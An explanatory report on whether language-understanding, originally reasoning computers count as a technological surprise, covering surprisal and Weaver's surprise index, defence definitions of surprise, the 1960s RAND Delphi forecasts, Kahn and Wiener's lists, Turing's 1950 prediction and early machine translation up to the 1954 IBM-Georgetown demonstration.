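# Whether computers that understand language and reason originally would be a major technological surprise

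## What would make a technology a surprise

Forecasters have regularly written about computers that understand ordinary language and produce good original thought since the first electronic machines of the 1940s. In the 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked panels of experts when such computers would arrive, and the forecasters Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener included them in their lists of likely and less likely inventions. Programs that converse in fluent prose came into general use in the 2020s, and people have disagreed ever since about whether this was a major surprise. They disagree partly about who predicted what and when, but much of the disagreement arises because people use "surprise" to mean different things, and because "understand" and "original" each have at least two senses.

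### Four things that can surprise

A technology can surprise people by being possible at all, by when it arrives, by how it works, or by what it leads to. Someone can be right about some of these and badly wrong about the rest.

Powered flight surprised people by being possible. The Defense Science Board (2009), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, recounts this example in its study of military surprise. On 9 October 1903, the *New York Times* published an article predicting that a working flying machine was one million to ten million years away. On the same day, Orville Wright noted in his diary that assembly had begun, and the Wright brothers flew that December. The newspaper's forecast was nominally about timing, but a date that distant effectively meant that powered flight was impossible.

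The timing of the Soviet atomic bomb was a surprise. Hiroshima had shown that such a bomb was possible, and American intelligence expected the Soviets to build one eventually. They tested one in August 1949, at least five years ahead of American intelligence estimates, according to the Hoover Institution paper *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026).

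The mechanism was the surprising thing about prions, which are infectious agents made of protein. Doctors and vets already knew that the diseases prions cause could pass from one body to another, but the 1982 discovery challenged the dominant view that anything infectious must carry DNA or RNA. Clear examples are harder to find among inventions than among scientific discoveries like this one, perhaps because inventors usually have a rough idea of how a thing will work before they get it working.

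The effects of the printing press surprised people. According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, Gutenberg invented the press in the 1430s and needed about fifteen years to print a full book, and the press took another fifty years to spread across Europe. A visitor to the workshop could have understood the machine in an afternoon, but could not have predicted from how it worked the much later changes in schooling, science and finally who held power.

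Someone in 1980 might have expected that computers would converse by 2025 and that engineers would write the rules of grammar into them by hand. That person would have been right that conversing computers were possible, about right on the date, and wrong about the method, so there is no single answer to whether the technology surprised them.

### Surprise in bits

Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, has a measure for how surprising an event is, the surprisal. Let p be the probability that a person gave to an event before it happened. Then

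surprisal = −log₂(p)

and the unit is the bit. An event that someone gave 50% carries 1 bit, the same as the result of a coin toss. An event given 3% carries −log₂(0.03), which is about 5 bits, or roughly the surprise of five heads in a row. Because of the logarithm, the surprisals of independent events add up: two separate events at 50% each have a joint probability of 25% and carry 2 bits. A forecaster who said "never", and meant a probability of exactly zero, has no finite surprisal at all if the thing then happens.

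The measure behaves oddly with dates. Suppose a forecaster is certain that a machine will arrive within fifty years and has no idea when, so that each year gets 2%. Whichever year it arrives, the surprisal of that year is 5.6 bits, more than for the event at 3%. Yet this forecaster has no reason to be astonished. The American mathematician Warren Weaver saw the difficulty in 1948 and proposed a "surprise index" to deal with it. As Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, sets it out, one squares the probability of every possible outcome, adds up the squares, and divides the sum by the probability of the outcome that came about:

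Sᵢ = (Σⱼ pⱼ²) / pᵢ

The numerator is the average probability of the outcome that occurs, so the index compares what happened with what one should normally expect. If all outcomes are equally likely, the index is 1 however many there are, so none is surprising even when each is rare.

| What happened | Probability given beforehand | Surprisal | Weaver's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A yes-or-no event at even odds | 50% | 1.0 bit | 1.0 |
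| A yes-or-no event thought unlikely | 10% | 3.3 bits | 8.2 |
| A yes-or-no event thought very unlikely | 3% | 5.1 bits | 31.4 |
| Arrival in one of fifty equally likely years | 2% | 5.6 bits | 1.0 |

To measure surprise against a dated forecast, we can turn the forecast into a yes-or-no question ("Had it arrived by 2000?") and take the surprisal of the answer. If the question uses the forecaster's median date, the year by which they gave the technology a 50% chance of arriving, either answer has a surprisal of 1 bit, which is a very mild surprise.

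*Human Perception of Surprise (2018)*, a study of how well computed surprise matches what people feel, criticizes surprisal for using "unlikely" as a stand-in for "unexpected" and ignoring what people believed beforehand. This criticism is fair when a computer calculates p by counting how often words occur, but it is much weaker when p is a number that a forecaster stated, because then p is the forecaster's belief.

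*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) counts 18 mathematical definitions of surprise used in neuroscience and psychology, and finds no consensus among researchers. It groups them by what they measure: the gap between a prediction and an observation, the probability that the environment has changed, surprise corrected for how confident the person was, and how far the observation changes the person's beliefs. In its example, someone opens the curtains and sees fresh snow after a forecast of sunshine. The surprise could be that the prediction failed, or that the person must now trust the weather forecast less.

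Surprisal measures only how unlikely an event seemed beforehand. A linguist might have given even odds to conversing computers by 2025, assuming that somebody would first have to write down the rules of language and a great deal of common sense. If the computers then arrived without anyone having done this, the event would carry only 1 bit of surprisal for her, but she might have to rethink most of what she believed about language. Surprise at how something works tends to be of this sort, and the probability she gave to the computers' arrival doesn't measure it.

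### Whose expectation, and when

The probability p of a technology appearing depends on who is estimating it, so the same technology can surprise some people more than others. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model (a program trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of a text). Langan Riekhof and Lin describe a strategic shock among American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. Most AI researchers were much less surprised, because they had read the publications and patents, which were public.

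*Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise* (John and Stein, 2010) quotes the futurist Peter Schwartz, who similarly says that something can be a strategic surprise for one country and not for another because its impact is uneven. In the case of DeepSeek, knowledge was also uneven.

For computers that use language, at least three groups matter: specialists in AI, scientists in other fields, and the general public. If they had given the event probabilities of 50%, 10% and 3% (invented for illustration), it would have carried about 1, 3 and 5 bits of surprise, so how surprising it was would depend on the group. The specialists know the technology best, but their estimates aren't enough on their own, because they have careers invested in it, which may push those estimates up, and because knowing a technology helps less with predicting its consequences. History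 of Computer Communications, an account of early networking, ranks electronic mail as by far the biggest surprise of the ARPANET, the network that American engineers built to link large shared computers.

The date of a forecast matters as much as who made it. A researcher might reasonably have given conversing machines a 3% chance in one decade and a 60% chance three decades later, after watching the work advance. The day before a product launches, the people who built it give it nearly 100%. Almost anything looks expected if one asks late enough, and people who are asked afterwards tend to remember having known. Only a dated probability that someone wrote down beforehand is of much use. The Soviet bomb is a good example of surprise partly because American intelligence had written down its estimates, and historians can compare them with the date of the test.

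### How defence and intelligence studies define it

Armed forces have the most practical interest in the subject, and they have not settled on a definition either. The National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter*, the record of a 2009 symposium of people who write and use technical intelligence, states that no standard one exists. The participants worked with a list from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which has four entries:

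- a major breakthrough in science or engineering, which is rare;
- the revelation of progress that another party had made in secret, such as the Soviet Union's continued production of biological agents after it had pledged to stop;
- "temporal surprise", when someone develops a technology faster than others anticipated;
- a new application of existing means, such as the use of airliners as weapons on 11 September 2001.

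The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study for the US Army, still used this list and described surprise in general as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience. The list overlaps with the distinctions above. Temporal surprise is surprise at the date, and a new application is one of the things a technology can lead to. Whether secret progress is a surprise depends on whose probability is used, since the people who keep the secret are not surprised. The list has no separate entry for surprise at how a technology works, because commanders need to know what a weapon does and when it will reach the field, but not whether its mechanism upsets a theory.

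John and Stein report that armed forces are rarely surprised by the existence of a new technology. Much more often, the surprise is that someone has used an old technology in a new way or developed an anticipated one unexpectedly quickly. In both cases, we would expect people to have known about the idea for a long time. So if military experience is any guide, people having long talked about thinking machines does not rule out a surprise.

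The Defense Science Board also distinguishes "known" surprises from "surprising" ones. Known surprises are those the country should have seen coming but did not adequately prepare for, and the board includes attacks on computer networks, attacks on satellites and nuclear attacks among them. Surprising surprises are those the country might have anticipated, but which were hard to pick out from hundreds or thousands of other possibilities. The United States was slow to prepare after Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 to warn that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt first responded with a study at $6,000 a year, and the board estimates that the country lost two years. A country that prepares slowly can be caught unprepared by something it thinks quite likely, which can cause great trouble even though its surprisal is small.

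The board reviewed the main cases of the previous half century, from Pearl Harbor to roadside bombs in Iraq, and concluded that somebody had foreseen nearly every one. This is weaker evidence of foresight than it sounds. With enough people making predictions, somebody foresees almost everything, including many things that never happen, and investigators know which warning to look for only after the event. A single early prediction that computers would understand language therefore proves very little. Whether such computers would be a surprise depends on how much weight informed people as a group gave the prediction at the time.

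Langan Riekhof and Lin offer the most recent definition. They define a *strategic* technological surprise as a development that "significantly and unexpectedly" overturns core planning assumptions, changes a strategic domain and so requires a major response. Decision makers are unprepared for the technology's emergence, timing, application, spread or implications. Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that the need for a response makes the label partly discretionary, because policymakers decide what they respond to. This makes the definition awkward for testing old forecasts, since a surprise would no longer count as strategic if the government chose not to respond.

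A workable definition of a technological surprise is a technical development that informed people thought unlikely, or were unprepared for, before it came. Both low expectation and lack of preparation recur in these documents. People can be unprepared for a development they thought likely, as at a university whose staff had expected essay-writing software for years but had never discussed what to do about it.

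### Two senses of "understand" and "original"

All this assumes that one can tell whether the event has happened. That is easy with a bomb or an aeroplane, but whether a machine understands language depends on what understanding is.

A machine understands natural language in the behavioural sense if it responds well to what people say and write. For example, when told that Ann left her umbrella at the café and came home soaked, it can answer that the weather was rainy, and it does as well across stories, instructions, jokes and ambiguous requests. People can test this from its answers alone, without examining how it works. A machine understands language in the inner sense if it grasps what the words mean. This requires that "rain" be about something for the machine, rather than just a word it handles in ways that suit people who know what rain is.

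The inner sense has an old connection with the mathematics above. In his introduction to Shannon's theory (*Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*), Weaver warned readers not to confuse information with meaning, since a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can carry the same amount of information. Engineers train language models to lower the surprisal of text, which is the kind of quantity Weaver distinguished from meaning. A sceptic can cite this distinction to doubt that such training gives a model a grasp of meaning. But Weaver also wrote that the engineering side need not be irrelevant to the semantic side, which offers some support to anyone who thinks that good enough prediction requires a grasp of meaning.

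Original thought also has a behavioural and an inner sense. In the behavioural sense, it means producing ideas, arguments or results that are new, valuable and not copied from the material the system was given. Experts can check this, at least roughly, by searching the literature and judging the work. In the inner sense, the machine must also be the source of the idea. A kaleidoscope makes new and pretty patterns, for example, but it doesn't think of them. A machine would also fall short if the credit really belonged to its programmers, the person who posed the question, or the people who wrote the texts it learned from.

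A forecast can be scored only if it uses the behavioural senses of "understand" and "reason", because surprisal can be calculated only for an event that observers agree has occurred. There is no agreed test for the inner senses. They are still meaningful, and for many people they matter most, but a forecast about them may stay unresolved indefinitely.

Four views of the question have formed around these ambiguities. The first is that informed people expected such machines all along and were uncertain only about the date. The second is that command of language and originality were beyond any machine that people could then foresee. The third is that the surprise was the method that worked. The fourth is that no such machine exists yet. People who hold the first or third view usually have behaviour in mind, while those who hold the fourth often mean understanding or authorship in the inner sense.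 The second view has been expressed in both senses, sometimes by the same writer. So two people who agree on every observable fact about a machine can differ on whether it fulfils an old prediction without contradicting each other, because they may mean different things by the prediction.

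## Where lists of future inventions placed thinking machines

In the best-known lists of future inventions from the 1960s, forecasters usually treated thinking machines as an old idea that engineers would sooner or later carry out, and some gave a date. The claim sometimes made that such lists present computers with a command of language as an unexpected breakthrough is therefore mostly wrong. Forecasters were more doubtful about the most ambitious versions, and at least one later author called such machines wild cards, meaning improbable events with very large effects.

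It would be odd to find many unexpected breakthroughs on a list of future inventions, because anyone who writes down an invention has already thought of it. A listed invention can't be unexpected in the way that X-rays were, only in the weaker sense that the author thinks it improbable, and many lists don't mention probability. So we can't learn much from a category's name until we know what the author meant by it.

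### Clarke's two columns

Arthur C. Clarke, the British science-fiction writer, divided a table of inventions and discoveries in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) into "The Unexpected" and "The Expected". He listed robots, the table's closest entry to a thinking machine, as expected. The same column included cars, flying machines, submarines, spaceships and telephones, as well as death rays, invisibility, levitation, immortality and telepathy. The unexpected column included X-rays, nuclear energy, radio, photography, relativity and transistors.

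Clarke's "expected" column lists ideas that people had entertained for a very long time, whether or not he thought them likely. Engineers had achieved some of them, and others, such as communicating with the dead, might be impossible. The "unexpected" column lists only things that scientists and inventors had already found or made, so Clarke could not have put a future invention there, however likely or unlikely he thought it was. His table shows that people had imagined robots for centuries, which nobody disputes, but it gives no probability for them.

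The American writer Kevin Kelly attributes to Clarke a test for telling the two groups apart, which is whether the invention would perplex a brilliant inventor of the past. In his own discussion, Clarke imagines Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin looking at modern machines. He thinks they would soon see how a car or a helicopter worked, but would not understand a television set, a nuclear reactor or an electronic computer, because the parts of those machines depend on physics that nobody knew before the twentieth century.

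Thinking machines can both pass and fail this test. Leonardo drew plans for a mechanical knight, and he would have understood at once what a metal servant was for, even one that took spoken orders. He could not have understood a transistor. The same machine is therefore expected if we call it a robot and unexpected if we call it a computer. Clarke's columns reflect how old an idea is, while the test Kelly describes is whether someone could follow the mechanism. Like the person in 1980 who expected grammar rules written by hand, someone can be familiar with the idea of a machine and still be baffled by how it works.

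### How the RAND panels worked

Clarke also took part in a more systematic attempt, a Delphi survey for the RAND Corporation described in Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). Experts answered a series of questionnaires separately and saw a summary of the group's answers before each new round. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 replied to at least one questionnaire, including 35 RAND staff and seven RAND consultants. Besides Clarke, the outsiders who agreed to be named included the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, the physicist Dennis Gabor and the philosopher Carl Hempel. The breakdown by profession includes 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists and five writers, but has no category for computer specialists.

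Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14 or 15 people returned each one. The panels were small, and their membership changed a good deal from round to round.

In the first round, members of the science panel named inventions they considered both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer hoped that asking about needs would turn up some sudden advances as well as extensions of existing technology, since need often prompts invention. They condensed the replies into 49 items. In the second round, respondents spread a probability of 100% across a series of periods in which each item might arrive. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each respondent gave the item an even chance, then took the median and quartiles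 of those years. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988, so the middle half of the answers fell between those years.

After that round, the organizers judged that the panel broadly agreed on ten of the 49 items, and they picked 17 of the remaining 39 for further questions. In the third and fourth rounds, respondents saw the majority view, and anyone who disagreed could give a reason, which the organizers passed on to the rest. The organizers also reworded items that seemed ambiguous.

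A process like this is bound to favour what people already expect. An item had to occur to somebody, sound feasible, and interest the organizers enough to stay in. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged this. They divided future events into the expected and the unexpected, and wrote that such a study "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected, spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs" and had to concentrate on narrowing down the dates of things that could be extrapolated from the present. One of their respondents predicted that scientists would soon realize that nobody can successfully forecast the future, because it depends on discoveries and inventions not yet made.

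The RAND results include breeding intelligent apes for low-grade labour, so we learn very little from the fact that they also include thinking machines. The dates, and the amount of disagreement about them, are much more informative.

### Translators by the 1970s

Two of the panels considered machine translation, and both expected it soon. The science panel's item, "automated language translators", came fourth of 31 when Gordon and Helmer ranked the items by median date. It fell between new ultra-light building materials, with a median of 1971, and reliable weather forecasts, at 1975. A later secondary table gives its median as 1972. The automation panel's item, an "automatic language translator" with correct grammar, came tenth of 25, between air traffic control that tracks every aircraft, at 1974, and the widespread use of automatic decision-making by managers, at 1979.

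The two estimates are close, and both place the machines' arrival within about fifteen years. When Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' answers into a picture of the world in 1984, they included automatic translating machines without special comment, alongside a worldwide system of communication satellites.

Neither wording mentions understanding. A translation could be grammatical and still get the meaning wrong, and two respondents could give the same date even if one pictured rough translations of technical papers and the other pictured good translations of novels. Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and they regretted asking for a single date for things that were bound to develop gradually, of which translation seems a clear example.

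It also makes the forecast easy to grade generously. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short retrospective for RAND, lists automated language translators among the predictions that came true. These do exist, but Bauman grades whether a prediction came true, not whether it did so on time. By that standard, almost any forecast succeeds eventually unless it predicts something impossible. She is stricter about population, noting that the panel expected eight billion people by 2100 and the world had 7.8 billion by 2020.

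### A machine that scores above 150

The automation panel also considered a machine much closer to the subject of this report. The final wording was:

- availability of a machine which "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150, where "comprehend" means, behaviouristically, that it can respond to questions printed in English and possibly accompanied by diagrams.

The median panelist gave such a machine even odds of existing by 1990. A quarter of the panel put the even-odds year at 1984 or earlier, and another quarter put it after 2000.

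The item was originally about computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth. In the second round, the automation panel's upper quartile for it was "never", so at least a quarter of the answers ruled it out. The science panel considered much the same phrase, and its consensus was that this would not happen for decades, if ever. Gordon and Helmer then replaced the automation panel's item with the machine that comprehends IQ tests. The new wording had a median of 1995 and quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the last round they added the explanation of "comprehend", and the quartiles narrowed to 1984 and 2000.

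Panellists who disagreed about whether machines would surpass humanity largely agreed on when one would do well in a printed test. The panel came close to consensus only after it had, in effect, chosen the behavioural sense of understanding over the inner one. The organizers did not attribute this entirely to better wording, since they found that rewording questions had not consistently helped. By then the respondents had also seen one another's views, and the panel's membership had partly changed. Before the final round, they were given the reasoning of a minority who expected the machine within twenty years because researchers would have solved problems such as general pattern recognition by then. Some respondents may have found this persuasive, and others may have just moved towards the majority.

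It helps to compare the item with others in the same survey:

| Development | Median date | Middle half of the answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | 1972–1988 |
| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 | 1980–2000 |
| A machine that scores above 150 in IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 |
| General immunization against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 |
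| Direct link between brain and computer (automation panel) | 2010 | 1985–2600 |
| Direct link between brain and computer (science panel) | 2020 | 1990–never |
| Education by recording information directly on the brain | 2600 | 1997–never |

The IQ machine appears among large engineering projects that most of the panel thought would work, such as fusion power, and far from the brain-recording scheme, for which at least a quarter of the answers were "never". The automation panel even placed it before newspapers that readers would print at home.

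We can also check whether the panel was unusually divided about it. Across the survey, Gordon and Helmer found that the gap between the quartiles was on average about as long as the wait until the median date, with roughly a third of the gap falling before the median. The IQ machine's median was 26 years away, so one would expect quartiles of about

1964 + (2/3 × 26) ≈ 1981 and 1964 + (5/3 × 26) ≈ 2007.

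The actual quartiles were 1984 and 2000, a gap of 16 years instead of 26. The panel agreed rather closely by the standards of this survey.

Three of the panels, including the one on automation, also gave the year by which they were 90% confident an event would happen. For events with a median before 2000, that year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the median year. If the IQ machine followed the same pattern, the panel would have been 90% confident of having it by about 2011. The panel did not state this date, which is estimated from an average over many items, but it suggests that the panel thought the machine far from improbable.

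Their agreement is still weak evidence of what informed people in general believed. There were too few of them, and just over half of all the respondents in the study worked for RAND or advised it. One respondent complained in the margin that he would prefer one expert's opinion to that of several experts "diluted by a multitude of incompetent guessers". Using medians also gives little weight to extreme opinions, as Gordon and Helmer admitted, even though such an opinion may prove right.

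### Computers as colleagues

An IQ test does not measure original thought in the sense used here. Whoever wrote the questions already knows the answers, so a machine could score 150 without producing anything new. None of the dated items in the RAND study describes a machine that has good ideas of its own.

The study comes near the subject once, in a list of ideas from the panels that had surprised the organizers. Gordon and Helmer wrote that they had failed to anticipate the use of computers as "colleagues" rather than servants or slaves, an idea that at least one respondent had raised. The list also included the notion of an actual symbiosis of man and machine, and the fact that the panel had not rejected the control of gravity outright. This is the only place where the study applies a label like "unexpected" to thinking machines, and the label refers to the fact that the idea came up.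 Gordon and Helmer added that a different set of items might have surprised other people.

By 1967 the idea of thinking machines no longer seemed strange to Helmer. In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, a paper for a conference in Tokyo, Helmer (1967) sorted developments by how likely they were to be part of the world of 2000. He put automated translation in the highest category, "virtually certain". He put highly intelligent machines that would act as effective collaborators of scientists and engineers in the second, which he described as still very probable. He put the direct link between brain and computer in the third, for developments that were less probable but still had a good chance.

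Being an effective collaborator in science is a better match for original thought than the IQ test is, because a collaborator has to contribute something. But the wording doesn't require the ideas to come from the machine, so a very fast calculating assistant might also count.

Helmer's forecasts were often too optimistic. His virtual certainties also included a permanent colony on the Moon, and he thought people would almost certainly have landed on Mars. The developments he considered very probable included competitive fusion power, artificial life in a test tube and immunization against every bacterial and viral disease. His forecasts are still evidence of what he expected, and he plainly didn't expect intelligent machines to be a surprise.

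Helmer also explained why he was hopeful about computers in general. By his figures, electronic components had become 100 times smaller, 100,000 times faster and 100,000 times cheaper over the twenty years to the mid-1960s. He expected the world's computing power to keep doubling every year for the next decade. He foresaw computers that were easier to program, with screens on which designers could build up moving images of their ideas. These points concern speed, price and convenience, and don't explain how a machine would come to know what a sentence means or tell a good idea from a bad one. Perhaps Helmer assumed that enough speed would solve these problems, or that somebody would find the method when the machines were ready.

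### Kahn and Wiener's "less likely" inventions

*The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, is the most likely source of the belief that forecasters classed thinking machines as improbable. It lists one hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. Item 76 is the widespread use of computers for intellectual and professional work, including translation and serving, to some degree, as an "intellectual collaborator". A second list, of 25 less likely possibilities, begins with "true" artificial intelligence.

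"Less likely" here means less likely than the hundred. Kahn and Wiener thought the 25 important enough to deserve attention, and they followed them with a third list of ten radical possibilities that included antigravity and interstellar travel. True artificial intelligence was therefore in the middle group, with items such as practical fusion power, suspended animation and the artificial growth of new limbs and organs. This group is closer to a list of things they wouldn't have bet on than a list of things they did not expect, though the heading alone could suggest otherwise.

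Fusion and intelligent machines repeatedly appear together in these forecasts. The RAND panels expected them four years apart. Helmer called both very probable, and in the same year Kahn and Wiener rated both one step less likely. The forecasters differed more in their general optimism than over computers in particular.

Kahn and Wiener were more hopeful in their 1967 *Daedalus* essay, "The Next Thirty-Three Years", than in the heading of their second list. They supposed that computers might keep becoming ten times more capable every two or three years until the end of the century. By 2000, they wrote, computers were likely to match or surpass some of the most human-like intellectual abilities, perhaps including some aesthetic and creative ones. They acknowledged that this was not certain, but thought that if computers turned out to be unable to equal people in certain characteristically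 human abilities, this would be among the most important discoveries of the twentieth century.

This passage leaves open whether there is any limit on what machines can do, and treats finding one as the surprise. That is nearly the opposite of calling creative machines an unexpected breakthrough.

The essay and the list can be reconciled if Kahn and Wiener set a high bar for "true" intelligence. A computer could match some creative abilities, translate, and help with research while falling well short of that bar. The two RAND panels drew a similar line. Both doubted that machines would become the leading intelligence on earth, but the automation panel accepted a machine that was good at tests. In all of these cases, the forecasters expected machines to do useful tasks but hesitated to predict general intelligence. It is hard to say on which side of the line they would have put a machine that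 talks fluently about anything. It does what item 76 describes, but it does so much more that Kahn and Wiener might have moved it to the second list.

Richard Albright later had experts grade the hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener had called very likely, and published the results in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). The experts judged roughly half of the forecasts correct, with about 80% correct in computing and communications and below 50% in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in cost and performance, which made progress in computing easier to extrapolate. This is good evidence that Kahn and Wiener were right to trust the trend for ordinary uses of computers. It is much weaker evidence about thinking machines, because most of the successful forecasts were of things like faster communication and wider use of computers,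 which need little beyond cheap hardware.

### Wild cards and later surveys

The clearest example of a list that does treat thinking machines as improbable came thirty years later. *Out of the Blue* (1997), by the American futurist John Petersen, is a collection of wild cards, meaning events with low probability and great impact, and it includes computers and robots that think like humans. An author who mainly wants to warn about great impact may not be very strict about the probability, and Petersen's other wild cards range from the fairly plausible to time travel. The entry does at least show that a professional futurist in 1997 thought people were not prepared for a thinking machine. By then the RAND panel's median date for the IQ machine had passed, and a reasonable person might well have come to think such a machine less likely.

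Surveys that ask when inventions will appear don't usually ask whether they would be a surprise. In *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1973), Oscar Firschein and colleagues used a Delphi survey to ask people who worked in the field when various products of AI research would appear and what their effects would be. The Japanese government began a series of much larger Delphi surveys in 1971 and has repeated them about every five years, with automatic translation and interpretation among the topics. Respondents to surveys like these can express doubt by naming a distant year or answering "never." The published result is a date with a spread around it, and readers have to infer from that spread whether the experts would have been surprised.

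### Why some items looked more likely than others

The forecasters rarely explained individual placements, so any account of what guided them is partly guesswork. Their choices seem to have depended on whether they could see a trend, whether they had a familiar comparison, and whether the invention seemed to need a discovery nobody had made.

Trends helped most with the near-term items. Gordon and Helmer set out to concentrate on what could be extrapolated, and machine translation was already a working research field in 1964, so a better translator looked like a continuation of existing work. But a trend in one quantity can be mistaken for progress in another. Forecasters had real figures for the price and speed of components, and used them to support expectations about intelligence, which nobody was measuring.

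Comparisons with people made the other machines easier to imagine. Household robots appear in the RAND results as slaves, other machines were to be translators, colleagues or collaborators, and the IQ test was designed for humans. Such comparisons also give some reason to think an invention is possible, since human brains already do the work, but they don't show how to build it. Birds had shown for thousands of years that flight was possible, yet the *New York Times* still suggested that a flying machine was a million years away.

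The science panel ranked inventions lower when they needed an unknown discovery. Nobody could name the next step towards gravity control, telepathic communication or recording knowledge directly on the brain, so all three came late. The forecasters evidently didn't see the IQ machine this way, or they would have given it a much later date or a wider spread of dates. The minority who expected it early named one missing step, general pattern recognition, and assumed that researchers were about to take it.

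They may have misjudged which group the machine belonged to. If teaching a computer to use English needed a discovery as unforeseen as those in Clarke's first column, then thinking machines were an expected invention that depended on an unexpected one, and a list with one line per invention cannot show this. Someone could have placed the machine correctly on every list and still have been astonished to learn how it worked.

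## The view that it was expected and only the date was uncertain

Most of the forecasters on those panels gave a year without saying why. Several early computer scientists gave reasons for expecting thinking machines and thought only the date was uncertain. The British mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, worded his forecast more carefully than the others did.

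### Turing's fifty years

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, both out of sight, and has to decide which is which. The machine tries to pass as human, while the person tries to help the interrogator.

In 1950, Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the computer after five minutes of questioning. He expected these computers to have about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage.

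These terms are less demanding than they may sound. The machine only had to fool ordinary people three times in ten after five minutes of questioning. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would fool them half the time, because they could only guess. The forecast is still precise enough that experimenters could test language models against it more than seventy years later.

He also predicted that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object. The first forecast could easily come true without this one, since people might still object to the phrase after a machine had won the game.

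Turing started from the mathematical fact that a digital computer with enough storage, enough speed and the right program can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. Nobody would therefore have to invent special hardware for thinking. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he favoured the low end. He thought that people used only a small part of it for the higher kinds of thinking, and that 10⁹ would be enough for the game. This was half the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and engineers could already build a store of 10⁷. Existing machines were probably fast enough, because some of their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

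That left the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

This matches the storage Turing thought the machine needed, assuming everyone worked every day and discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a much simpler program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. The teacher would use rewards, punishments and instructions in a symbolic language, and would often not know what was happening inside the machine. Turing had tried this with one such machine, but he considered his teaching too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

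Turing called his forecast a conjecture and said he had no very convincing positive arguments for it. He was less definite about originality than about conversation. He compared most human minds to an atomic pile too small to sustain a reaction, because an idea put into them produces less than one idea in return. He said a few minds respond with a whole theory, and asked whether a machine could do the same, but he didn't say when that might happen.

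### Translation as code-breaking

Turing was writing for philosophers. Machine translation, the use of computers to translate text between human languages, first led the wider public to expect computers with a command of language. Hutchins (1997), a historian of machine translation, credits Warren Weaver with effectively launching American research in the field through a memorandum of July 1949. Weaver, who also devised the surprise index, was then at the Rockefeller Foundation, a charity that funds research.

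*Translation* (Weaver, 1949) begins with a wartime story. A mathematician who knew Turkish encoded a Turkish message of about a hundred words for a colleague who wanted to test a deciphering technique. The colleague came back the next day with a string of letters and thought he had failed, but he had recovered the message almost without error. He knew no Turkish and didn't know that the message was in Turkish. Weaver guessed that the technique relied on the frequencies and patterns of letters, and that all languages might share statistical properties of this kind. He wrote that when he looked at a Russian article, he told himself that it was "really written in English, but it has been coded in some strange symbols".

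The story shows a flaw in the analogy, because the colleague deciphered the message and still couldn't read it. Someone who knew Turkish had to recognize the language, and would then have had to translate the message. Hutchins (1999) writes that machine translation researchers soon recognized the fallacy in Weaver's argument.

Weaver's argument from context was better. The word "fast" can mean "rapid" or "motionless", and a reader who sees one word at a time through a slit in a mask cannot tell which is meant. Widening the slit to show enough words on either side makes the meaning clear. Weaver proposed using statistics to find how many words of context a machine would need. He also cited a 1943 theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, which implied that a suitable machine could draw any legitimate conclusion from a finite set of premises. He reasoned that translation was at least formally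 solvable to the extent that language is logical.

Weaver thought machine translation with some stated percentage of error was almost surely attainable, though "perfect" translation almost surely was not, and he gave no date. He had also failed to convince the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who replied in 1947 that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for any mechanical scheme to hold much promise. Weaver found this very discouraging because he thought Wiener was ideally qualified to judge.

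### The demonstration of January 1954

Less than five years after the memorandum, on 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a program that translated Russian into English. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), describes an operator who knew no Russian punching more than sixty sentences on to cards. The computer printed a translation of each, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech," within six or seven seconds.

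The program had a dictionary of 250 Russian words, stems and endings, and six rules. The rules used code numbers attached to the dictionary entries. For example, "major general" in Russian is *gyeneral mayor*. The entry for *mayor* carried the number 110, which made the computer check whether the word before it carried the number 21. The entry for *gyeneral* did, so the computer printed the two English words in reverse order. Other rules chose between two possible translations of a word by checking the numbers on neighbouring words.

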